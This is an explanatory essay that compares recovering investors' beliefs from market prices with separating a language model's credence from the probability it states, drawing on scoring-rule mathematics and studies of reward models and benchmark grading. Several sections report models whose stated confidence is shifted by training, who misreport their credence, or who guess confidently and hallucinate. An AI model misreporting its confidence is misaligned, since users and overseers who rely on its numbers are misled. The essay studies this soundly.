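# Separating a language model's beliefs from the probabilities it is trained to state

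## Market prices, beliefs and a language model's stated probabilities

When someone asks a large language model how likely something is, it will usually give an answer, such as "70%" or "fairly likely". Developers' training can reward hedging or sounding sure, which can change the stated probability without changing any belief behind it. The answer may therefore not show how strongly the model believes the claim, though many people assume it does. Economists face a similar problem when they try to infer investors' beliefs from market prices. The market case is easier to follow because the arithmetic takes only a few lines.

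### Prices that mix belief with value

Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of a crash next year is 10%. Interest rates are zero, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a crash as it is otherwise, because they lose jobs and savings in a crash. One contract pays a dollar if the crash comes, and another pays a dollar if it doesn't. Investors value the first in proportion to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the second in proportion to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Holding both guarantees a dollar, so the two prices must add up to a dollar. Dividing each value by their sum, 1.1, gives a price of about 18 cents for the crash contract and 82 cents for the other. An observer who reads the first price as a probability gets 18%, although everyone in the market believes the probability is 10%.

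The 10% is the event's real-world probability. The 18% is its market-implied, or risk-neutral, probability, which an observer gets from prices by treating investors as if they did not care about risk. The factor that converts the first into the second (here 1.82 in a crash and 0.91 otherwise) is the stochastic discount factor. For any number of states, a state's risk-neutral probability is the price of a dollar payable in that state multiplied by the risk-free return (Chen and Kay, 2026, *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing*). These probabilities are positive, add up to one and price every asset correctly, but they need not match how often the states actually occur.

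The 18% and the 10% measure different things, so the 18% is not a failed estimate of the 10%. *Market-Based Expectations as a Tool for Policymakers* (Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, 2016) argues that a central bank should often prefer the market-implied figure, because it reflects how much households would suffer in each state, which a purely statistical forecast leaves out. Mistaking one figure for the other causes problems, and no one can tell from the price alone how much of it reflects belief.

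Prediction markets let people bet directly on events, which seems to make their prices easier to read as probabilities. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest, a contract pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. By April 2026 the two platforms had passed 150 billion dollars in lifetime trading. According to *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026), their growth rests on the claim that a contract's price is the market's probability. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) found Kalshi's forecasts of interest rates and inflation about as good as those of professional forecasters, or better. But they caution that, as in the crash example, the prices give risk-neutral probabilities, which compensation for risk may distort.

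Having to lock up money until a market closes can also distort its prices. In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and within days "Yes" was trading steadily at 3%. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025) explains why traders did not bet the price down. To take the roughly $13,000 on offer from the "Yes" side, they would have had to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year for a return of about 1%, less than US government bonds paid. "Yes" buyers did not need to believe in the event either. Some were probably betting that "No" holders would later sell to free up cash for other markets, which would raise the "Yes" price.

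In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) model a contract's price as its expected payoff multiplied by a discount factor, $P = E[X] \cdot D(\tau)$. Here $X$ is 1 if the contract pays and 0 if it doesn't, and $D$ is at most 1 and shrinks as the wait $\tau$ until payment grows. For months the "No" side of the market on Christ's return traded around 96 cents, which is consistent with near certainty and a 4% discount. PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don't Want You to Know* reports that insiders call this kind of contract the "Jesus bond".

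Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount from contracts that traders had priced as near-certain for at least a week. Belief in those contracts was already close to known, so the discount had to account for most of the gap between the price and a dollar. They then divided prices by the discount. Among contracts at 90 cents or more, those with longer to run had paid out more often than their prices implied, and the correction removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern. The method worked as far as it did because it used information from outside the price, but it doesn't recover belief exactly, since any doubt left in the "near-certain" contracts gets counted as discount.

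### Frequency, credence and stated probability

In the crash example, everyone knew the true probability, so belief matched frequency. With a language model the two can differ, and there are three quantities to compare. The first is how often the event happens in similar cases. The second is the model's credence, its degree of belief in the claim, from 0 to 1. The third is the stated probability, the number or phrase the model writes when asked.

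Suppose 60% of a group of patients recover. A model's credence in recovery is 0.8 for each patient, but its training rewarded caution, so it writes "60%". The stated probability matches the recovery rate exactly but is 20 points below the model's credence. The reward shift is the part of such a gap that comes from what training rewarded.

In this analogy, the stated probability corresponds to the price, and whatever training rewarded corresponds to the investors' need for money. The analogy has two limits. First, if the prices of the two crash contracts added up to more than a dollar, traders could profit from the mismatch and would correct it, but nobody profits in that way from a model that gives 60% to both a claim and its negation. Second, investors value a dollar more in a crash, whereas the developers choose what training rewards, and the model may have learned only a habit of phrasing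 from those rewards, not a preference.

The word "credence" is also provisional. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) conclude that it is at least plausible that models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if credences exist, the usual measurements may not track them. *Are language models rational?* (2024) identifies the main obstacle to attributing credences, which is that a model's probabilities are about the next piece of text, not how strongly the model believes anything. Some writers deny that models have credences. Until that dispute is settled, "credence" means whatever a recovery method would recover, if there is anything to recover.

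### How a model is made, and three ways to read its confidence

A language model begins as a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it on a huge amount of text, gradually adjusting its parameters so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. The result is a base model. It produces text by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding the token to the text and repeating. For example, it may continue "Who directed Fight Club?" with "David" and then "Fincher".

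Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on answers that a program can check. This stage accounts for a growing share of recent gains in ability, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's international scientific review of AI. During post-training, developers can also reward what the model says about its own confidence, and the match between its confidence and its accuracy can get worse.

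Keeling and Street sort the usual measurements of a model's confidence into three groups, and their film example serves for all of them:

- **A stated number.** The researcher asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it writes "75%".
- **Agreement among repeated answers.** The researcher asks who directed the film 100 times. If 95 answers name Fincher, the confidence is about 95%; if 40 do, and the rest split between Tarantino and Coppola, it is about 40%.
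- **Token probabilities.** The researcher gives the model the claim, asks "True or False?", and looks up the probability that the output layer assigns to "True".

The three often barely move together, though they should if they all measured the same quantity. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the token probabilities of answers explained only 4.9% of the variance in the confidence stated for them. Noise in the stated numbers can't account for most of the unexplained variance, because when the same questions and answers came up a second time, the first round of stated numbers explained 40% of the variance in the second.

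Token probabilities also depend on the preceding text and on how an answer is worded. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and changed only the text before each answer. The average token score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, so no simple rescaling converts one set of scores into the other. This is partly because token probabilities also reflect how people phrase things. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss that a text can report as "Heads" or as "The coin landed on Heads". Both strings describe the same event, and its probability is split between them according to how people tend to write.

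The categories of token probability and stated confidence can overlap. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes a token-based confidence by averaging the ten digits that could follow "0." in the model's confidence statement, weighted by their probabilities. This measures the number the model was about to state, so if reward shifted the stated number, it would shift this measure too.

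There is evidence on the other side, at least for strong models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a hidden belief for each case from many of a model's responses. For the best models, a single stated probability retained over 90% of that belief's predictive power; for weak ones, it retained much less. So a capable model's stated number may summarise its other outputs well. I am less confident that it equals the model's credence, because if training shifted all of the outputs together, they would still agree.

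### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability it states. Market prices can be tested in the same way. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. If 60 of 100 claims are true, a forecaster that gives every claim a probability of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

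A scoring rule grades each forecast against what happened. The Brier score, one of the most common, is the squared distance between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster whose credence is $q$ expects the event with probability $q$, and so expects a loss of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term on the right doesn't depend on what the forecaster states. The first is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the forecaster minimizes its own expected loss by stating its actual credence. With a credence of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, and stating 0.9 raises it to 0.25. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

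Small changes to the rule destroy the property. Suppose a trainer counts errors double whenever the event happens, perhaps because missed warnings do more harm than false alarms. The expected loss becomes $2q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 2q/(1+q)$. A model with a credence of 10% therefore does best by stating 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. This matches the price of the crash contract, for the same reason.

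### Who needs which number

Someone who acts on a stated probability usually has a decision threshold, a probability above which they switch from one action to another. For example, an engineer might close a bridge if the risk of failure is above 15%. If the model's credence is 10% but it writes "18%", the engineer would close the bridge. The engineer may have set the threshold at 15% because a failure would do so much harm, in which case that harm has been counted twice, once in the model's training and once in the threshold. An engineer who knew that the 18% already included the right weighting could use it unchanged, much as Feldman and colleagues want central banks to use market-implied figures, but the engineer can't tell from the number alone what weighting it includes.

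The engineer can use a record of past outcomes to correct the model's stated probabilities without knowing its credences. If claims that the model puts at 18% come true 10% of the time, the engineer can read every "18%" as 10%. This correction is called recalibration. It is much less useful for one-off questions, or for questions whose answers nobody will learn for decades.

The gap also matters when the model itself acts, for instance as an agent that writes code or spends money. An overseer who asks the model how risky a step is wants the probability that guides its behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) therefore records the stated probability, the action and the true outcome separately, and tests whether a nearly rational agent that believed the stated probabilities could have acted as the model did.

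Recalibration does not make a model more honest, because it fits the stated probability to actual outcomes, not to the model's credence. Keeling and Street point out that developers who work on honest models want them to be truthful about their own internal states as well as accurate. They quote a 2022 warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. The model that had a credence of 0.8 but wrote "60%" about patients of whom 60% recovered gave its users an accurate probability but misreported its credence. Writing "80%" would have been honest but would have overstated the patients' chance of recovery.

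## Why a stated probability alone cannot reveal a belief

The crash contract's price of 18 cents is consistent with many beliefs. Investors may give a crash a 10% chance and value a dollar twice as much in a crash as otherwise. They may give it an 18% chance and value a dollar the same either way, or a 31% chance and value a dollar half as much in a crash. Each combination produces the same price for the contract and for its opposite, so no amount of price data could show which one is correct. Economists call this a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value.

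### More unknowns than prices

The general version of the problem has an economy that moves between $n$ states, such as "normal" and "crash". In finance notation,

$$q_{ij} = s_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the price, when the economy is in state $i$, of a dollar payable if it moves to state $j$. The probability of that move is $p_{ij}$, and $s_{ij}$ is the discount factor. (When the discussion returns to language models, $q$ will again mean credence and $p$ the stated probability.)

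With $n$ states, there are $n^2$ prices. The unknowns are $n^2$ discount factors and $n(n-1)$ probabilities, since the probabilities of all moves out of a state must add up to one. QuantEcon's online lecture *The Recovery Theorem* puts the total at $2n^2 - n$ unknowns against $n^2$ equations, or six unknowns and four equations for two states. Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman point out in *Misspecified Recovery* (2015) that rival explanations are easy to build. Multiplying each probability by a positive number $h_{ij}$, chosen so that the probabilities still add up to one, and dividing the matching discount factor by the same number leaves the prices unchanged.

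In *The Recovery Theorem*, the economist Stephen Ross (2015) noted that the risk-neutral probability of a 25% fall in the US stock market within a month, calculated from option prices, was higher than past returns suggested. The prices alone could not show whether investors expected such falls more often than history warranted or were paying heavily for insurance against them. Separate measurements of investors' risk aversion had not settled the question, because estimates of the usual coefficient ranged from two or three to 500.

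### Ross's recovery theorem and the reply to it

Ross showed that prices are enough if the discount factors have a particular form:

$$s_{ij} = \delta\,\frac{u_j}{u_i}.$$

$\delta$ is a single discount for waiting, and $u_i$ is the value of an extra dollar in state $i$. The restriction makes this value depend only on the economy's current state, not on how it got there. It reduces the $n^2$ unknown discount factors to $n$ unknowns, which are $\delta$ and the $n-1$ ratios between the $u$'s. Together with the $n(n-1)$ unknown probabilities, that gives $n^2$ unknowns for $n^2$ prices.

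Two states are enough to see it work. Suppose that in normal times a dollar payable next year costs 81 cents if it is conditional on normal times and 18 cents if it is conditional on a crash. In a crash, the same two contracts cost 22.5 and 45 cents. Let $m$ be the worth of a dollar in a crash relative to normal times. The probabilities out of each state must add up to one, which gives

$$0.81 + \frac{0.18}{m} = \delta, \qquad 0.225\,m + 0.45 = \delta.$$

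The only positive solution is $m = 2$ and $\delta = 0.9$. The probability of a crash next year is then 0.18/(0.9 × 2), or 10%. With more states, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees exactly one positive solution, as long as the economy can eventually get from any state to any other.

The method estimates how much investors fear each state entirely from how interest rates differ between states. A guaranteed dollar next year costs 99 cents in normal times (81 + 18) but only 67.5 cents in a crash. If it cost the same in both, the calculation would return the risk-neutral probabilities, as QuantEcon shows.

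Recovering probabilities from prices also requires knowing, when there is no crash, what prices would be in one. Jensen, Lando and Pedersen (2019), in *Generalized recovery*, compare this to knowing prices in "parallel universes". Ross avoided this requirement by using options with several expiry dates and assuming that the same pattern of prices and probabilities repeats in every period.

Borovička and colleagues found that when the restriction on discount factors is false, the calculation still produces one well-behaved set of probabilities, but not the investors' own. The true discount factor can contain an extra component, the $h_{ij}$ from before, which the calculation moves into the probabilities. They call the result the long-term risk-neutral probability because it includes the risk adjustments that dominate the pricing of payments far in the future.

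Suppose investors in normal times really give a crash a 5% chance, with discount factors of 3.6 for a crash and about 0.85 otherwise. The prices are still 18 and 81 cents, so Ross's method still returns 10%, and the mistake can't be detected from the prices. Borovička and colleagues show that the restriction fails in some widely used models of the economy. It can fail when shocks do permanent damage, and when investors care about what today's news implies for the distant future. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), they also cited estimates from market data in which the extra component was substantial.

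### Later tests on stock options

Jackwerth and Menner (2020) ran the most thorough test of Ross's method in *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?* They used options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1986 to 2017. On 380 monthly dates, they recovered a probability distribution for the next month's return, then checked where the actual return fell in it. If the distributions were right, about 10% of returns would fall in each tenth of the distribution. They ran four statistical tests on each of four versions of the method, and every test rejected every version at the 5% level.

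The details of the failure fit the theory. With few constraints, the method implied monthly interest rates that ranged from −98% to 576% across states on one typical day in 2010. When Jackwerth and Menner forced the rates into a plausible range, the recovered probabilities were almost risk-neutral, as one would expect from a method that can use only differences in interest rates.

Two simple benchmarks passed all four tests. One was the distribution of the previous five years' returns. The other corrected option prices using a fixed risk aversion of three, the value that fit best over the sample. Both used information about actual returns, which Ross's method was meant to work without.

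Other results are mixed. Audrino, Huitema and Ludwig (2021), in *An Empirical Implementation of the Ross Recovery Theorem as a Prediction Device*, found that trading on recovered probabilities beat trading on risk-neutral ones between 2000 and 2012. Jensen and colleagues dropped the assumption that every period looks the same, and found that the recovered figures predicted volatility fairly well but returns only weakly. Mu (2025), in *Ross Recovery Theorem, Risk-Free Rates, and Risk-Neutral Returns*, concluded that Ross's method adds little to risk-neutral probabilities.

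*Arbitrage-Based Recovery* (Horvath, 2024) reports the best result for a recovery method, which passed similar tests on more than 26 years of S&P 500 options. But Horvath also shows that when the states are defined by the price of a traded asset, ruling out free profits leaves only one possible discount factor, the inverse of the asset's return. The method's assumptions therefore already fix investors' attitude to risk, so it doesn't have to infer that attitude from the prices.

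All of these tests compare recovered probabilities with what happened, not with what investors believed. If investors were badly wrong for thirty years, a method that recovered their beliefs perfectly would also have failed these tests. The same problem applies to language models, because their credences may also be wrong.

### Weights on outcomes

An observer cannot work out a model's credence from a single stated probability, because that number also depends on at least one other unknown, the shift caused by the training reward. How hard it is to separate the two depends on what training rewarded. There are three kinds of reward to distinguish, and the market analogy fits only one of them exactly.

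Suppose first that the trainer cares more about some outcomes than others. Log loss, another proper scoring rule, charges a forecaster $-\log p$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-p)$ if it doesn't. The class-weighted version multiplies the first charge by $w_1$ and the second by $w_0$. As Gans (2026) shows in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a model with credence $q$ then does best by stating

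$$p = \frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q + w_0(1-q)}.$$

This multiplies the odds by $w_1/w_0$. Giving the event double weight therefore turns a credence of 10% into a report of 18%, as with the double-weighted Brier score.

The weight on an outcome plays exactly the same role here as the value of a dollar in a state does in markets. It creates the same ambiguity, so a stated 18% could reflect a credence of 10%, 18% or 31%, depending on the weights.

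An observer who knows the weights can reverse the formula by dividing the odds by $w_1/w_0$. In practice this may not work cleanly. Developers usually add penalties on complexity to the loss, and these pull a model's outputs towards the middle by an amount that doesn't scale with the weights. Gans notes that the effect of a given pair of weights then varies from model to model. (He also proves that, under certain conditions, weighted training leaves less information in the outputs, which no formula could restore.)

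### A bonus for how a report sounds

Human raters may simply prefer answers that sound sure, or answers that sound modest, whatever turns out to be true. A simple way to model this is to reward a forecaster with the negative of its Brier loss plus a bonus of $k(p-\tfrac12)^2$. A positive $k$ rewards numbers far from 50%, and a negative $k$ rewards hedging. The expected reward is

$$-(p-q)^2 - q(1-q) + k\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

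For $k$ below 1, it is highest at

$$p = \tfrac12 + \frac{q-\tfrac12}{1-k},$$

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. A report of 90% then fits a credence of 90% with $k = 0$, 80% with $k = 0.25$, or 70% with $k = 0.5$. The cautious model that wrote "60%" about patients while its credence was 80% corresponds to $k = -2$.

Knowing $k$ is not always enough to recover the model's credence from its report. With $k = 0.5$, the best report is 100% for every credence from 75% up, so a fairly confident model and a nearly certain one state the same probability. If $k$ is 1 or more, the model does best by stating 0% or 100% every time, so its report shows only whether its credence was above or below 50%.

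The market analogy is loose here because the bonus depends on the stated number, not on the outcome. Weighting the outcomes could still produce the same report, but the weight needed changes with the credence. With $k = 0.5$, a credence of 60% becomes 70%, as if the event counted about 1.6 times as much as its absence, while a credence of 70% becomes 90%, as if it counted almost four times as much. The market equivalent would be a discount factor that depended on the probability it multiplied.

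### Rewards on whole answers

Much post-training scores whole answers. A program or a model of human preferences gives each answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. A penalty of strength $\beta$ discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. When the penalty is the standard one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), the best possible result is

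$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the answer.

Suppose the reference model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, and the higher reward for "yes" multiplies its odds by four. The trained model then answers "yes" 86% of the time (2.4/2.8). If the developers double $\beta$, the same rewards only double the odds, and the model answers "yes" 75% of the time.

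Gans treats training on human feedback as this kind of exponential reweighting. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) analyse a recent method that explicitly aims for such a target, and point out that it can only preserve or reweight kinds of output the reference model already produces.

The arithmetic is the same as for outcome weights, since both multiply odds. But here the odds are those of a model writing a certain text, which need not match its credence in anything. This is clearest when the text is itself a probability. Suppose the reference model writes "70%" six times in ten and "90%" four times in ten. Raters prefer the more confident answer whether or not the claim is true, and training on their preferences quadruples the odds of that answer. The model then writes "90%" about 73% of the time, and its average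 stated probability rises from 78% to about 85%.

If training had reached its optimum, an observer with access to both the trained model and the reference model could work out the rewards, up to a constant, by comparing the two models' probabilities. Undoing the rewards would then recover how the reference model tends to answer, which may or may not express a credence.

### Whether asking more questions helps

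Ross got extra equations from the fact that probabilities add up to one. Something similar can work for a language model. Suppose training doubled the weight on "yes" outcomes, whatever the question, so that the model overstates the probability of both a claim and its negation. If its credence in a crash is 10%, it states 18% for a crash and 95% for no crash. These add up to 113%, which reveals the shift. Multiplying the two stated odds (2/9 and 18) gives 4, and the square root of that is the weight, 2. An observer can then divide the stated odds of a crash by 2 to recover the 10% credence.

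This works only because the observer assumed that the weight follows the word "yes" and that the model's credences are coherent. If the double weight attaches to crashes however the question is worded, the model states 18% and 82%, which add up to 100%, so the observer can't detect the shift. The same is true of the bonus for sounding sure, which leaves the two answers adding up to 100% for any $k$. And if the model's credences are incoherent, its answers may not add up to 100% even without a reward shift.

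### Why choices may not settle the matter

Decision theorists have long measured an agent's beliefs from its choices rather than its statements. One method is to offer someone a choice between a dollar if a crash comes and a lottery ticket that pays a dollar with known probability $x$, then adjust $x$ until they don't mind which they get. If a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the crash comes, $x$ is their credence that it will.

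Someone's choices between bets may not reveal their credence in a crash if a dollar is worth twice as much to them in a crash as otherwise. Economists call this state-dependent utility. If their credence is $q$, a bet that pays a dollar in a crash is worth $2q$ to them. A lottery ticket that pays a dollar with probability $x$ is worth $x(2q + 1 - q)$, because it too might pay during a crash. The two are equal when $x = 2q/(1+q)$, which is about 18% for a credence of 10%. Someone with a credence of 18% who values a dollar equally in all states would make the same choices, so the choices can't show which person is which.

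Stakes outside the experiment have the same effect. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988) examines three ways of eliciting probabilities (lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes) and shows that an expert's other stakes in the event can distort all of them. Suppose a researcher pays a homeowner by the Brier score to forecast a flood. If money is worth twice as much to the homeowner after a flood, errors count double when a flood occurs, so the best report for a credence of 10% is 18%, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

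Kadane and Winkler found particularly extreme results for a market in equilibrium. This may be because, as with the crash contracts, an investor who has traded as much as they want values one more contract at exactly its price. A small bet would therefore elicit 18% from every such investor, whatever they believed. Kadane and Winkler also discuss a "no-stakes" condition, under which the expert has nothing else to gain or lose from the event.

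Several economists have tried to separate belief from value by adding another kind of evidence. Jacques Drèze used the choices people make about influencing events. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, added the preferences people would have under a hypothetical probability. If the person in the lottery example chooses as if a crash had a 50% chance, they become indifferent at $x$ = 67%, so a dollar is worth twice as much to them in a crash. After adjusting for that factor, the 18% from their actual choices gives a credence of 10%.

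The method depends on people carrying their real values into the hypothetical case. It also has a formal problem, as *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out: the hypothetical probability is arbitrary, and the system does not guarantee a unique belief. A related approach does guarantee a unique belief. It adds preferences over lotteries whose prizes combine a state and a reward, such as "a crash, with $100 in hand". *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises this approach. These preferences are also hypothetical, because nobody can hand out a crash as a prize.

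Hypothetical questions are easy to ask a language model, but post-training may have shaped its answers to them too. A person's bets on a flood depend partly on how much money would be worth to them in a flood. A model has no money, but training can affect its choices in a similar way, for example by giving it a strong tendency to avoid one type of error. Experiments on models' choices must therefore establish the models' goals as well as their behavior.

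### What extra information would identify a credence

One way to separate a belief from a stated probability is to use outcomes and assume that beliefs are accurate, which economists call rational expectations. In finance, economists estimate the probabilities from a long record of which states followed which, then divide the prices by those probabilities to get the discount factors. The equivalent for a language model is to recalibrate its stated probabilities against outcomes and assume that the corrected numbers are its credences.

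That claim holds only if the model's credences were calibrated before training shifted its reports. Suppose a model has a credence of 80% in each of a group of claims, reward-based training pushes its reports up to 90%, and 60% of the claims are true. Recalibration turns a stated 90% into 60%, which is 20 points below the model's credence. Of the 30-point correction, 10 points undo the effect of the reward and 20 correct the model's own overconfidence, but we can't separate the two using outcomes alone. The assumption of calibrated credences is therefore least useful for telling whether a model is sincerely wrong or misreporting its beliefs.

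A second option is to know the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour, gives the example of professional tennis players. We can reasonably assume that a server wants to win, so their choice of serve direction shows what they believe about their chances. A developer who knows the weights, the size of a bonus or the reference model can likewise try to reverse the formulas above. But a model may have learned something slightly different from the reward its developers wrote down. If the reward came from human raters, the developers may not know how much the raters liked confident answers.

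When the reward is unknown, varying the stakes can help separate a model's credence from the effect of the stakes on its actions. If an experimenter changes what the model gains or loses from an error but keeps the evidence the same, its actions should change while its credence does not. This works only if the model responds to the stakes it is told about and has no others.

Unlike with a market, researchers can also record a model's internal activations before it writes a number and compare them across instructions or stages of training. But these recordings alone don't show which internal quantity, if any, is the credence. If researchers identify one by training a probe to predict which claims are true, they are again relying on outcomes, and the probe may pick up evidence about the truth that the model never uses as a belief.

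## How training rewards shift stated confidence

The bonus for sounding sure or for hedging has so far been an assumption about what training might reward. In practice, two features of how models are developed favour assertive answers, and researchers have measured the effects of both. There is much less evidence that development favours hedging.

### Grading that makes guessing free

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with credence $q$ in its best answer therefore has an expected score of $q$ if it answers and zero if it abstains. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models still state falsehoods confidently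 after post-training. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the expected score for answering is

$$q - L(1-q),$$

which is above zero only when $q$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. The table gives the expected score for answering at four credences. Abstaining always scores zero.

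| Credence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested equivalent scoring rules on four frontier models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model 4,326 short factual questions and explained the scoring in the prompt. The models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

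The same experiment shows why a developer might leave the problem alone. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. With a penalty of 1 for each error, this raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21. But it also cut the model's accuracy from 49% to 36%, so a developer who compares versions by accuracy would reject the change.

According to OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate*, evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause false answers. They influence which data, methods and models developers choose. Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing directly during training, because it often rewards a model only for correct final answers. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), this often makes calibration worse.

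Right-or-wrong grading rewards a model for answering but doesn't score the probability it states. If the model adds "I'm 40% sure" to its answer, the number doesn't affect its reward. The model gains nothing by exaggerating, but its calibration could still drift because the grading does nothing to keep the stated probability accurate.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

Training on human preferences can directly change the probability a language model states. The rewards often come from a reward model, which developers train to give the higher score to whichever of two answers people preferred. If the reward model scores answers higher for expressing confidence, the language model will learn to express more of it.

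Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour stated confidence, using about 3,000 pairs of answers from a standard benchmark for reward models. They made two copies of each answer, then added a confidence score of 7 to 10 (out of 10) to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. When the answer was the better one in its pair, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy higher in 2,884 cases and the low-confidence copy higher in 89. It also favoured high confidence for the worse answers, by 2,598 to 374, so it was not just rewarding confidence in good answers.

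Stated confidence could affect a rating more than the quality of the answer did. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM rated the better answer higher in 92% of pairs. When Leng and colleagues attached a low confidence score to the better answer and a high one to the worse, the share fell to 41%. The bias was much weaker in a second model, Tulu-2-DPO, which rated high confidence above low by 1,780 to 1,205 for the better answers and by 1,755 to 1,222 for the worse.

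The simple bonus described earlier rewarded stated probabilities far from 50% in either direction. These reward models gave higher scores to high probabilities than to low ones, so training with them would raise a language model's stated confidence even in an answer that was probably wrong.

Language models state higher confidence after training with a reward model. Leng and colleagues tested two models on multiple-choice questions before and after this training. The models' confidence scores were spread across the scale before training and clustered near the top afterwards. The researchers also retrained a reward model to favour high confidence only on the better answers. A language model trained with it had a calibration error on maths problems 6.4 points lower than one trained in the usual way. This is good evidence that the original reward model's bias towards high confidence was part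 of the cause.

It is less clear that the bias comes from human raters. Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models rarely includes confidence scores, so ArmoRM may score a stated confidence of 9 above a 2 as a side effect of something else it learned. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that express uncertainty, but offers no new measurements.

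### Is there an opposite push towards hedging?

Developers might also train models to hedge too much, for instance if critics punish developers more for a model's confident mistakes than for its unhelpful caution. Some incentive of this kind exists. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI ranks declining to answer below a correct answer but above a wrong one.

They also report that GPT-5-mini often abstained on the factual questions, while o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, so its abstentions had hidden some of what it could do. Whether it said "I don't know" therefore depended partly on the expected grading. But users often want a model to abstain when unsure, so this doesn't show that GPT-5-mini was too cautious.

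Direct measurements mostly show too little hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Some of the hedged correct answers may have been lucky guesses, for which a hedge was appropriate. The hedges were somewhat informative, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged answers.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models use little hedging language. It also cites Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or a user sounded anxious. Of these results, this one most resembles trained caution, but leaving out a probability is different from understating it, and nothing links the result to safety training.

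None of these studies compares the same model before and after safety training, so none can show that the training causes excess hedging. The effect may well exist in some models, but there is little evidence for it.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known comparison of training stages is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options A to D in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

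Kalai and colleagues explain why a base model tends to be calibrated. If its probabilities for some group of texts were consistently too high, scaling them down would reduce the loss that training minimizes, so training tends to remove the error. Post-training often optimizes a different objective, which may not correct such errors.

Developers rarely publish such comparisons now. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. More recent evidence therefore comes mainly from open models, where outside researchers can test the base versions.

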